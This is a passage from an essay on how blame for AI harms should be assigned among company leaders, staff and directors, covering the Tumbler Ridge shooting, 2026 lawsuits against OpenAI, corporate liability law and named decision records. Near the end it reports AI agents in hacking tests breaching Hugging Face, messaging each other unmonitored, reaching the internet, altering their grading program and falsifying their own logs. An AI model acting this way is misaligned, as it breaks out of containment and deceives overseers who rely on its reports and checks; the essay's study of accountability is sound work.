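FitzPatrick's answer seems better, at least for people who run companies. An executive has taken a well-paid job that includes finding out what her products do, so it is reasonable to expect her to ask, especially when the company has discussed the danger in public. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade before its own agents carried one out.

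Tracing has another difficulty, which Manuel Vargas pointed out in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005). People often couldn't have foreseen what their earlier choice would lead to. A founder who let testers report to the product manager when the company had 20 employees may have had no reason to expect trouble. But she has had a chance to reconsider every year since. If she kept failing to look at the results, her blame needn't depend on that first decision.

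In criminal law, wilful blindness means more than carelessness. The US Supreme Court held in 2011 that a person is wilfully blind if he believes there is a high probability some fact is true and deliberately acts to avoid learning it. A manager who suspects the next round of tests will reveal fatal doses, and cancels it for that reason, fits this definition. The executive who wants all problems "solved before they reach me" might not fit it, however bad her conduct is morally, because she has no particular danger in mind.

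### One warning sign each

All of this assumes that somebody could have discovered the danger by looking, but in a large company, each person may look carefully and find only a small part of it.

Suppose that 1 in 100 medicine assistants has a serious flaw in how it handles children's doses, and that each of three warning signs is five times as likely to appear if the flaw is present. A team that sees one sign should raise its estimate from 1% to about 5%. If three teams each see a different sign, and the signs are independent, someone who knew about all three would estimate about 56%. Each team can therefore be right to conclude from its own evidence that the product is probably fine, even though the company's combined evidence shows that it probably has the flaw.

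American courts have sometimes added up what a company's employees separately knew. In 1987 an appeals court upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals, after the trial judge had told the jury that the bank knew whatever its employees knew between them. That may be a sensible rule for fining a bank, but it can't make an individual employee guiltier, because none of them knew all of it.

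The employees' duties were smaller and easier to carry out. Each team should have passed on its warning sign, even if a 5% chance seemed low, and this might have taken one email. Vague doubts, like the testers' feeling that the April 2025 version of GPT-4o was slightly off, are also worth recording so that somebody can consider all the signs together. If nobody had that job, as may have been true of the early signs in the Hugging Face case, the executives who could have assigned it deserve most of the blame for the company's ignorance.

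### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a 17-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, about a dozen employees discussed telling the police and management decided against it. OpenAI banned the account. On 10 February 2026, at 18, she killed her mother and half-brother at home, five children and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself.

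Accounts of the discussion differ. The Standard relays that some employees thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the leaders to alert the authorities. Mother Jones (2026) reports that the leaders decided the case did not meet the company's threshold, a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. But Fortune (2026) reports that the dozen employees themselves decided not to report it, in which case nobody overruled them.

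*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports the victims' lawyers' allegation that OpenAI's investigations team found a credible threat to real people and recommended contacting the police. The lawyers say that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, rejected the advice and that Altman approved the rejection. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the decision. He said that the investigators report to him and that public relations played no part.

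How much blame the leaders deserve depends heavily on their motive. If the lawyers are right, leaders accepted a danger to strangers to protect the company's image, and ignored the people trained to assess threats. If Kwon is right, the company was weighing that danger against its users' privacy, which is a respectable concern. As Bond quotes him, Kwon doesn't say whether the investigators had recommended a referral.

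Two weeks after the shooting, OpenAI defended the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. Its vice-president for global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote that staff had not identified "credible and imminent planning" from what they could see in June. They may have been right. The attack came eight months later. American prosecutors accuse a man of conspiring with the user, and they date her messages to him about preparing the attack from November 2025.

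This defends the people who applied the threshold better than it defends the threshold itself. Police have more time to help or stop someone whose plans are still vague, so a rule that requires an attack to be imminent excludes many of the cases where a warning would be most useful. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, to allow for users who don't mention a target, a method and a time. She added that the company would report the account under the new criteria.

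A looser threshold has drawbacks, though. The Standard reports OpenAI's view that broader alerts could cause unintended harm. Suppose that 1 in 500 users who write such messages would go on to attack people, and that police could stop half of those attacks if they were told in time. A thousand reports would then prevent one attack and expose 998 harmless people to the police. Many people would accept that. If the figure were 1 in 50,000, preventing one attack would take 100,000 reports, and some police visits might harm people who were already ill or frightened. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which figure is closer to the truth, and OpenAI may not know either.

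The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *In the Wake of Tumbler Ridge, Can We Trade Privacy for Safety?* warns that automatic reporting is more complicated than it sounds. But in this case, about a dozen employees were already discussing the messages. Privacy is a stronger reason for not reading people's conversations than for staying silent after finding something alarming in them.

The police had been to the user's home several times because of the user's mental health, and had at some point seized guns there and later returned them. So the warning signs were split between the police and OpenAI, as well as within OpenAI. OpenAI's staff couldn't have known about the guns, but that was a reason to contact the police, who did know. A report might still have changed nothing, since the police already had cause for concern.

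O'Leary wrote in her letter that OpenAI had brought in outside experts to refine its criteria several months earlier, which would mean before the shooting. If the new criteria were in force by then, OpenAI could have used them to recheck the accounts it had recently banned for violence under the old criteria. That would have taken little effort, but she doesn't mention anyone doing it. She says the user had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released the user's name.

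Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in another case, OpenAI told a court it could not have known what the gunman at Florida State University was planning in April 2025. That argument is weaker for Tumbler Ridge, where employees had seen the warning signs and some had apparently understood them.

Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police. His apology doesn't settle whether the decision was unreasonable in June 2025, but the user's messages might. On 3 December 2026, a federal judge ordered that most of the chat logs be released on 8 December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had fought to keep them sealed. Only the messages from before the ban can show what information the staff had when they decided.

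### The same gamble with a different result

Suppose two companies release equally unreliable medicine assistants after the same ten days of testing. Each assistant tells a parent to give a child a fatal dose. The first parent follows the advice, and the second happens to check with a pharmacist first. Only the first company is responsible for a death, although neither company caused the difference.

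The philosopher Thomas Nagel discussed this problem in *Moral Luck* (1979). We think people aren't to blame for what they can't control, yet we blame a careless driver who kills a child far more than an equally careless driver who meets nobody on the road. Nagel thought neither attitude was easy to give up.

Michael Zimmerman suggested in *Taking Luck Seriously* (2002) that bad luck can give a person more to be blamed for without making them more blameworthy. On this view, the first company is to blame for a death and the second isn't, but their leaders deserve equally harsh judgement because they took the same risk with the same knowledge. This seems right, and it also fits Smith's doctor, who was no more careless than a colleague who left the same journal unread but never had to treat a premature baby. The first company still owes more because it has a family to compensate.

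A bad result can still be useful evidence. If two companies both say they tested carefully and one company's product kills someone, it is reasonable to suspect that company's testing first. Once investigators know how each product was actually tested, they can learn nothing more about blame from the result.

But knowing the outcome makes it hard to judge the evidence fairly. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) asked some people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% thought it should. They gave others the same information but added that the city had not paid and a flood had followed, and 57% of that group judged the city negligent. People who know about a shooting will find it similarly hard to read the earlier messages as the staff read them in June 2025.

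Investigators can partly correct for this by reconstructing what each decision-maker knew, or could easily have learned, at the time. For Tumbler Ridge, they could mix the user's messages from before the ban with those of other users whom OpenAI flagged in the same month, remove the names, and ask experienced threat assessors which cases they would have reported. If most assessors picked out this user, the leaders missed something they should have seen. If hardly any did, the decision was probably reasonable, even though the result was terrible.

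Investigators should examine some harmless launches the same way they examine harmful ones. Otherwise a company that skips its tests and gets lucky will look careful, and its executives will have reason to take the same gamble again.

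## Do lawsuits, penalties and named decision-makers put blame where it belongs?

Investigators need a company's records to work out what its decision-makers knew, and companies rarely hand those over unless a court or regulator makes them. At least eleven American states sued OpenAI between June and November 2026. Their cases may produce documents that settle some of the questions about GPT-4o and the Hugging Face breach, but a court can judge only the people and companies being sued.

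### Whom the 2026 lawsuits name

Florida sued five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman on 1 June (Florida Attorney General, 2026, *Complaint*). All ten claims except fraud are against Altman as well as the company. A federal judge sent the case back to a Florida court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

On 28 September Florida asked that court for a temporary injunction. Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe* that the order would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails and keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. The state argues that OpenAI's leaders have little basis to object, since they have publicly asked for restraint. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that Florida also wants the order to bind Altman.

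Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October in separate but coordinated cases, accusing it of endangering children and misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states have the same lawyers and that Iowa added a claim about the testing of AI agents. In Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded by pointing to parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, and said the company would keep strengthening its safeguards.

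Texas followed on 23 October and, like Florida, sued Altman personally (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). Elon Musk, a competitor of Altman's, is backing the Texas attorney general's campaign for the US Senate (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). The suit may still be a good one, but it shows why who gets sued is a poor guide to who is most to blame.

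| Who sued | Whom they sued | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, 1 June | Five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman | Court orders, damages and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation |
| Eight states, 14 October | OpenAI | Changes to ChatGPT, penalties and damages; in some cases, limits on self-improving models |
| Texas, 23 October | OpenAI and Sam Altman | A ban on ChatGPT for minors, $10,000 per violation and independent safety reviews |
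| Four nonprofits, 12 November | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business | Court orders only |
| California, 16 November | The OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group | Court orders and penalties |

No court is known to have decided whether any of these accusations is true.

A court order governs what someone does from now on, so it enforces forward-looking responsibility. The four nonprofits ask only for such an order in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*. They argue that five companies are building systems they don't understand and can't reliably control. The nonprofits could win without showing which executive was most at fault. Penalties and damages are based on what a defendant has already done, so they come closer to blame.

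California's lawsuit against OpenAI names no executive, although Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote in November that the company had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The suit does include "Does 1–100", placeholder defendants that let the state add people or companies later. Bonta also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. So the state may have named no executives only because it doesn't yet know who made the decisions.

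Prosecutors in Paris have been more willing to investigate individuals. In February 2026 they searched the French offices of X, Musk's social network, in an investigation that covers sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial produced by its chatbot, Grok. They summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews as the people who had managed the platform, formally or in practice. Musk called the search a political attack. A summons is not a charge, but this case shows that prosecutors can start by asking who ran a company.

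### How the law reaches a company and its officers

A company is the easiest defendant to hold liable. American companies normally have to pay for wrongs employees commit in the course of their jobs, even if managers had forbidden the conduct.

Sometimes a victim can win without showing that anyone was careless. Florida claims that ChatGPT is a defectively designed product. If a court agrees that it is a product, the state can win by showing that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. On the same theory, the child's family in the medicine case could recover money from the company without finding out who wrote "rare dosing error". That helps the family, but a successful lawsuit may reveal nothing about who was to blame.

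To hold an officer liable, a plaintiff generally has to show that the officer took part in the wrong, directed it or authorised it; a job title isn't enough. According to the legal commentator theinnovationattorney in *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, Florida's consumer law reaches officers who directed deceptive practices or knowingly permitted them. That standard is fairly close to the moral conditions for blame.

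Florida alleges that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features to launch and overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o. Its complaint supports the claim that he overruled staff only with the remark about the launch party that The Washington Post reported in 2024, and that remark doesn't mention Altman. OpenAI has said it cut no corners.

Another allegation would be easier to check. Florida alleges that in 2023 Altman, citing legal advice, told OpenAI's president that a new model needed no safety review. Asked about this, the company's general counsel allegedly replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". If a written exchange exists, a court can read it. Florida also spends seven paragraphs on Altman's earlier jobs at a phone app company and an investment firm. That history may affect whether a jury believes him, but it can't show who shortened the tests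 in 2024.

Legal terms can also sound harsher than what they describe. Under Florida's law, a violation is "willful" if the defendant knew *or should have known* that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. A court could therefore penalise Altman for a wilful violation without finding that he knew of any danger. The penalty might be right, because culpable ignorance is a real fault, but newspaper readers would probably assume that he knew.

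### Rats in the warehouse

The American responsible corporate officer doctrine goes further and lets courts convict executives who took no part in the offence. Its leading case is *United States v. Park* (1975).

John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration told him that rats had contaminated food in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. The agency later found rodents in the Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him about them in January 1972. Park consulted his staff, who told him that a vice-president was dealing with the problem. Inspectors returned in March and found more signs of rodents. A jury convicted Park on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

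The Supreme Court upheld the convictions. Prosecutors had to show that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. They did not have to prove that he intended it. An officer can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

Park himself seems to have deserved some blame. Delegating the problem to a vice-president was reasonable the first time, but after Philadelphia he had good reason to doubt the system he was relying on. If the New York Times report is right, the OpenAI executives who received the employees' emails about monitoring were in a similar position.

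But the rule could also convict an executive who had no warning, which is much harder to defend morally. Courts have occasionally jailed people under it. After eggs from their company gave thousands of people salmonella in 2010, Austin and Peter DeCoster each received three months in prison, although prosecutors did not show that either had known the eggs were contaminated.

The doctrine applies only where a law creates a suitable offence, mainly in food, medicines and pollution. If the medicine assistant counted as a medical device, the law Park was convicted under might apply to the chief executive who approved it. No equivalent federal offence covers releasing a sycophantic chatbot or running a hacking test without monitors. So prosecutors could perhaps charge the head of a small medical company over one child's death, but not the head of a much larger AI company over a more dangerous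 decision.

### Directors who never asked

Directors face a different kind of claim. Most large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, where courts have held since the *Caremark* decision of 1996 that directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee the company. Directors breach this duty if they set up no system for learning about serious problems, or if they have one and consciously ignore the problems it reveals. They must have acted in bad faith, not just carelessly.

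For years, plaintiffs who sued directors for failing to oversee their company almost never got far. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made such claims more realistic. Contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had killed three people. The company made little besides ice cream, yet its board had no food safety committee and no regular procedure for discussing food safety. Managers had seen repeated signs of contamination, but the board's minutes showed no discussion of them. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case against the directors proceed.

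A similar claim against Boeing's directors succeeded at the same early stage in 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people. The judge found it plausible that the board had made no real effort to monitor aircraft safety and had treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem.

Under these precedents, the medicine company's directors would be vulnerable to a lawsuit because they never asked about testing a product whose main danger was bad medical advice. OpenAI's directors would be much harder to sue. They have a safety committee, so a plaintiff would probably have to show that they knew of warnings and deliberately ignored them. The employees' emails reportedly went to executives, and nobody has shown that the directors saw them.

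The legal test is therefore more forgiving than the moral one. A director who attends every meeting of a safety committee but never asks an awkward question may be fairly safe in court, though he has failed at the main part of his job. Much of what people fear from AI companies is also still legal, and Delaware's judges have been more willing to punish directors for ignoring illegal conduct than for accepting a business risk that turned out badly.

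The duty also exists to protect the company. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, and any money goes to the company. Boeing's directors settled such a claim for $237.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. Their insurers paid the money to Boeing rather than to the families of the dead.

### The new AI laws fine companies

Under SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, a large developer can owe a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a violation such as lying about a serious risk, failing to report a safety incident or breaking its own published safety rules. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty. New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also penalises developers, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

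The European Union's AI Act allows far larger fines. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in sales could be fined up to €600 million. But the Act mostly exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so it may not have covered OpenAI's tests of the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face breach.

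All these penalties fall on the provider or developer, in practice the company. None of the three laws sets a fine for an executive who signs a false statement or a director who doesn't read it. This would satisfy Pettit and French much more than Thompson, who wanted individuals held responsible too.

The American amounts are also tiny relative to the companies' value. According to Florida's complaint, OpenAI is worth over $850 billion, so a $1 million penalty is to OpenAI about what ten cents is to someone with $85,000.

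Small penalties can add up if a court counts many violations, which may be why California is suing under its older unfair competition law as well as for public nuisance. The unfair competition law allows at most $2,500 per violation, but in 2022 an appeals court let the state collect about $302 million from Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh. The total came from more than 240,000 violations at $1,250 each.

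### Who pays when a company is fined?

A company pays a fine with money that would otherwise have gone to its owners, staff or customers. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit foundation, which exists partly to make AI safe, held about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%. If they still held those stakes, a $100 million penalty would cost the foundation roughly $26 million and Microsoft $27 million, while whoever approved the restart of the hacking tests might pay nothing.

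Owners can respond to a fine by hiring more careful managers, so it may still do some good. But a decision that is bad for the company can still be good for the person making it. Suppose the medicine company's chief executive owns 1% of its shares and will get a $2 million bonus for launching on time. If rushing the tests adds $20 million to the company's expected fines, it costs her about $200,000 through her shares, so she still comes out $1.8 million ahead. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he had no shares in OpenAI. An executive in that position wouldn't lose even the $200,000.

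Fines are also limited by what a company can pay. The law professor John Coffee called this the deterrence trap in *"No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick"* (1981). If a shortcut earns a company $50 million and there is a one in ten chance of getting caught, only a fine above $500 million would make the shortcut unprofitable on average. A company worth $300 million can't pay that much, so raising the fine further wouldn't deter it, though raising the chance of getting caught would help.

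The nonprofits' lawsuit suggests that the largest AI companies might have the same problem. It cites Anthropic's November warning to investors that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too great for the whole insurance industry to cover. If a disaster would bankrupt a company long before it had paid for the harm, the company has too little financial reason to prevent it.

### Insurance and indemnities

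When a plaintiff does sue a leader, the company or its insurer usually pays. Delaware law lets a company cover an officer's legal costs, as well as damages and fines owed to outsiders, if the officer acted in good faith and reasonably believed the conduct was in the company's interests. Most large companies also buy insurance for their directors and officers.

In *Outside Director Liability* (2006), Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or settlements with their own money. Directors of Enron and WorldCom were among those who paid, after two of the largest frauds in American history.

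This protection has gaps. Insurers generally won't cover deliberate wrongdoing, and California forbids them to pay penalties that the attorney general wins under the state's unfair competition law. Some insurance is reasonable, because few competent people would sit on a safety committee if they could lose their homes over one honest mistake. Insurers could also insist on better safety before covering a company, but Tom Baker and Sean Griffith found in *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010) that firms insuring directors and officers did very little to monitor the companies they covered.

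Insurance removes much of the financial burden, but Altman would still have to give evidence under oath, and any order against him personally would still bind him.

### How often do individuals face charges?

Prosecutors often settle with a company by agreeing not to pursue charges if it pays and reforms. The law professor Brandon Garrett examined 306 such agreements that American prosecutors made from 2001 to 2014. He reports in *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015) that prosecutors charged individuals in only about a third of the cases, and that the people charged were often not senior.

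Punishment looks far more common in *The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation* (2008). Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin followed 2,206 people whom American authorities had held responsible for false accounts between 1978 and 2006. About 93% lost their jobs, and 28% faced criminal charges.

The results differ mainly because Garrett began with companies that had admitted or settled wrongdoing and looked for individuals, while Karpoff and his co-authors began with individuals whom investigators had already identified. Together the studies suggest that managers face serious consequences once investigators identify them, but that investigators often don't identify anyone. Both studies mostly concern fraud, bribery and similar offences, in which somebody has usually broken a clear rule, so finding a culprit for a rushed safety test is likely to be harder.

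### Do penalties change what companies do?

Some companies offend again after being penalized. In 2021 the US deputy attorney general, Lisa Monaco, said that between 10% and 20% of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the Justice Department before. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), a research review by Sally Simpson and her colleagues, found little evidence that legal sanctions alone reduce offending, and better results when regulators combined several measures.

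Some of the best evidence is for inspections. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (2012), by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, compared 409 workplaces that California's workplace regulator had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that could have been chosen but weren't. Inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries afterwards, and the cost of their injuries fell by 26%. The study found no sign that they lost jobs or sales.

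Publicity can also improve compliance. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Johnson studied press releases in which the federal workplace regulator named companies with serious violations. Nearby workplaces in the same industry then followed the rules better. He estimated that one press release improved compliance as much as 210 additional inspections would have. The effect on AI companies could be smaller, because a company that is already in the news every day may fear a bad headline less than a warehouse owner does.

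There is less evidence on penalties for managers because managers rarely face them. One natural experiment comes from nineteenth-century New England, where new laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors. Bankers who married after the change had less to lose if their bank failed. *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), by Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran, compares them with bankers who had married earlier. Banks run by the better-protected men borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s.

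Personal exposure probably makes managers more careful, at least about money. But a bank failure is easy to recognise, and managers can see it coming in the accounts. An AI executive who cuts a test short may never learn whether it would have found anything. Regular inspections and a good chance of discovery would probably do more to change her behaviour than a heavier penalty she doesn't expect to face.

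### A name on every decision

Lawsuits come late, when everyone involved has a reason to remember events in their own favour. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI companies settle who is responsible before anything goes wrong. A company would record each important decision before acting on it, including the evidence, any objections, the name of the person who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or reverse the decision. Someone would add the outcome later.

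The owner of a decision must be a person with real authority, not a committee or a job title, so that someone can explain the decision afterwards. The challenger's pay and promotion must not depend on the decision going ahead. The record would show whether the owner accepted, overrode or ignored each warning. If the company later reviewed the decision, it would check whether the owner had answered the warnings in writing, and would not judge her by the outcome alone.

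The public would see a summary that named the decision's owner. An independent supervisor would keep the objectors' names confidential, so that a junior employee could object more safely.

The proposal also requires a shutdown procedure that someone has used or tested. An AI company could pick a harmless test run, tell the person on duty without warning to shut it down, and time how long it takes to switch off every copy. Such a drill at OpenAI in the spring of 2026 might have revealed the problem that slowed the shutdown in July. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts is worth testing the same way.

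Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in companies adopting the idea. They also accept that no theory proves their measures will work. But British banks have used something similar since 2016. Each bank must tell regulators which senior manager is responsible for each part of its business, and regulators can punish a manager who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their part.

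### What a record would have shown about Hugging Face

The invented entry below shows what the person who approved restarting the hacking tests on 7 July would have had to fill in. It uses facts that someone at OpenAI knew at the time.

| Question | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Who is deciding? | One executive, by name |
| What is the evidence that this is safe? | The security team has closed one route out and removed exposed passwords and keys |
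| Which warnings are still open? | On-call staff found agents exchanging messages on 27 June; a team saw an agent reach the internet in May; two employees say nobody is properly monitoring these tests |
| What is the answer to each? | To be completed before the restart |
| Who can stop the tests, and when did they last try it? | A named person on each shift, with the date of the last drill |

The row about warnings is the most useful. To fill it in, a leader of the July response would have had to ask other teams what they had seen, and one truthful answer about the agents' message channel could have delayed the restart.

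If the restart had gone ahead anyway, the record would have made blame much easier to place. If the entry had included the June finding, the owner would have known about it and could be asked why she went ahead. If on-call staff had logged the finding and the owner had never looked, she would have been careless. If nobody had logged it, investigators would turn to the staff who found it and to whoever had failed to give them somewhere to report it.

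The record would help only if people recognised that they were making a decision. The staff who let the run continue on 27 June may have felt they were leaving things as they were. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore also record earlier choices, such as which incidents the company treats as minor. A rule requiring an entry for every alert about unauthorised activity would have covered this case.

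The agents could have corrupted some of the evidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that agents in the July tests altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. A separate system has to record what agents do, so that their own logs aren't the only record.

A record would also have helped outsiders ask for the right documents. In August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general wrote to Altman about the breach. The Iowa Attorney General says they asked OpenAI to preserve all potentially relevant documents and to stop the tests until it could show it controlled them. They had to ask in general terms because they didn't know what existed. If companies had to disclose publicly that a decision record existed, a state could demand the entry for 7 July.

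That is also why a company's lawyers might hate the idea, since a clear written warning with a poor answer beside it would help anyone suing the company. Jurors have punished companies for analysing risks on paper, as Ford's case and Viscusi's experiments suggest, so executives might keep the real discussion out of the record. One remedy would be a law that treated a missing entry as evidence against the company, so that leaving a hard choice out of the record would be riskier than recording it honestly.

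### Scapegoats, paperwork and too much caution

A named owner can become a scapegoat. A company might choose someone who looks senior enough but lacks the budget or authority to refuse. The Uber safety driver was similarly blamed for a system she hadn't designed. In a milder British case, the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and up to 1.9 million of them couldn't get into their accounts. Regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million and its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. Abarca was partly at fault because he had failed to check properly that a supplier was ready. But the board had approved the move too, and the system of named managers made him much easier to punish than the directors as a group.

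Rosenbacke and colleagues try to prevent this by keeping the whole chain of evidence and objections beside the owner's name. It would also help if an owner who lacked the means to do the job could refuse it in writing. If the company then went ahead, the record would show who had failed to give her those means.

Paperwork is probably the more common danger. The effect of a surgical checklist, for example, depends heavily on how people use it. In a 2009 study of eight hospitals around the world, Alex Haynes and colleagues found that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when staff began using a short safety checklist. When Ontario required checklists at its hospitals, David Urbach and colleagues found that deaths at 101 of them went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that could have been chance. The eight hospitals in the first study had volunteered and had help changing how their teams worked,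 while some staff in Ontario may just have ticked the boxes.

An AI company could do the same with decision records. Somebody might write "monitoring in place" beside every warning, or add an objection after the launch to make the file look balanced. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest counting how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. If a company recorded 400 decisions in a year and not one had changed, its directors should suspect that the records were only a formality. But they shouldn't set a target for changed decisions, because managers could easily meet it by proposing bad ideas and then dropping them.

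Naming decision-makers can also make them too cautious. When New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the death rates of individual heart surgeons' patients, doctors and hospitals became choosier about whom they operated on. David Dranove and colleagues concluded in *Is More Information Better?* (2003) that sicker patients did worse as a result. An executive who knows she will be publicly named if a disaster happens has a similar reason to turn down anything risky, including products that would do more good than harm.

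Judging the medicine company's head of safety by the quality of her decision reduces this temptation but doesn't remove it, because the news covers deaths caused by a release but usually not deaths caused by a delay. She could reject one version of the assistant after another and never face an inquiry, even if parents without it were giving their children the wrong doses every week. A decision to hold back a useful product therefore also needs a named owner and written reasons.
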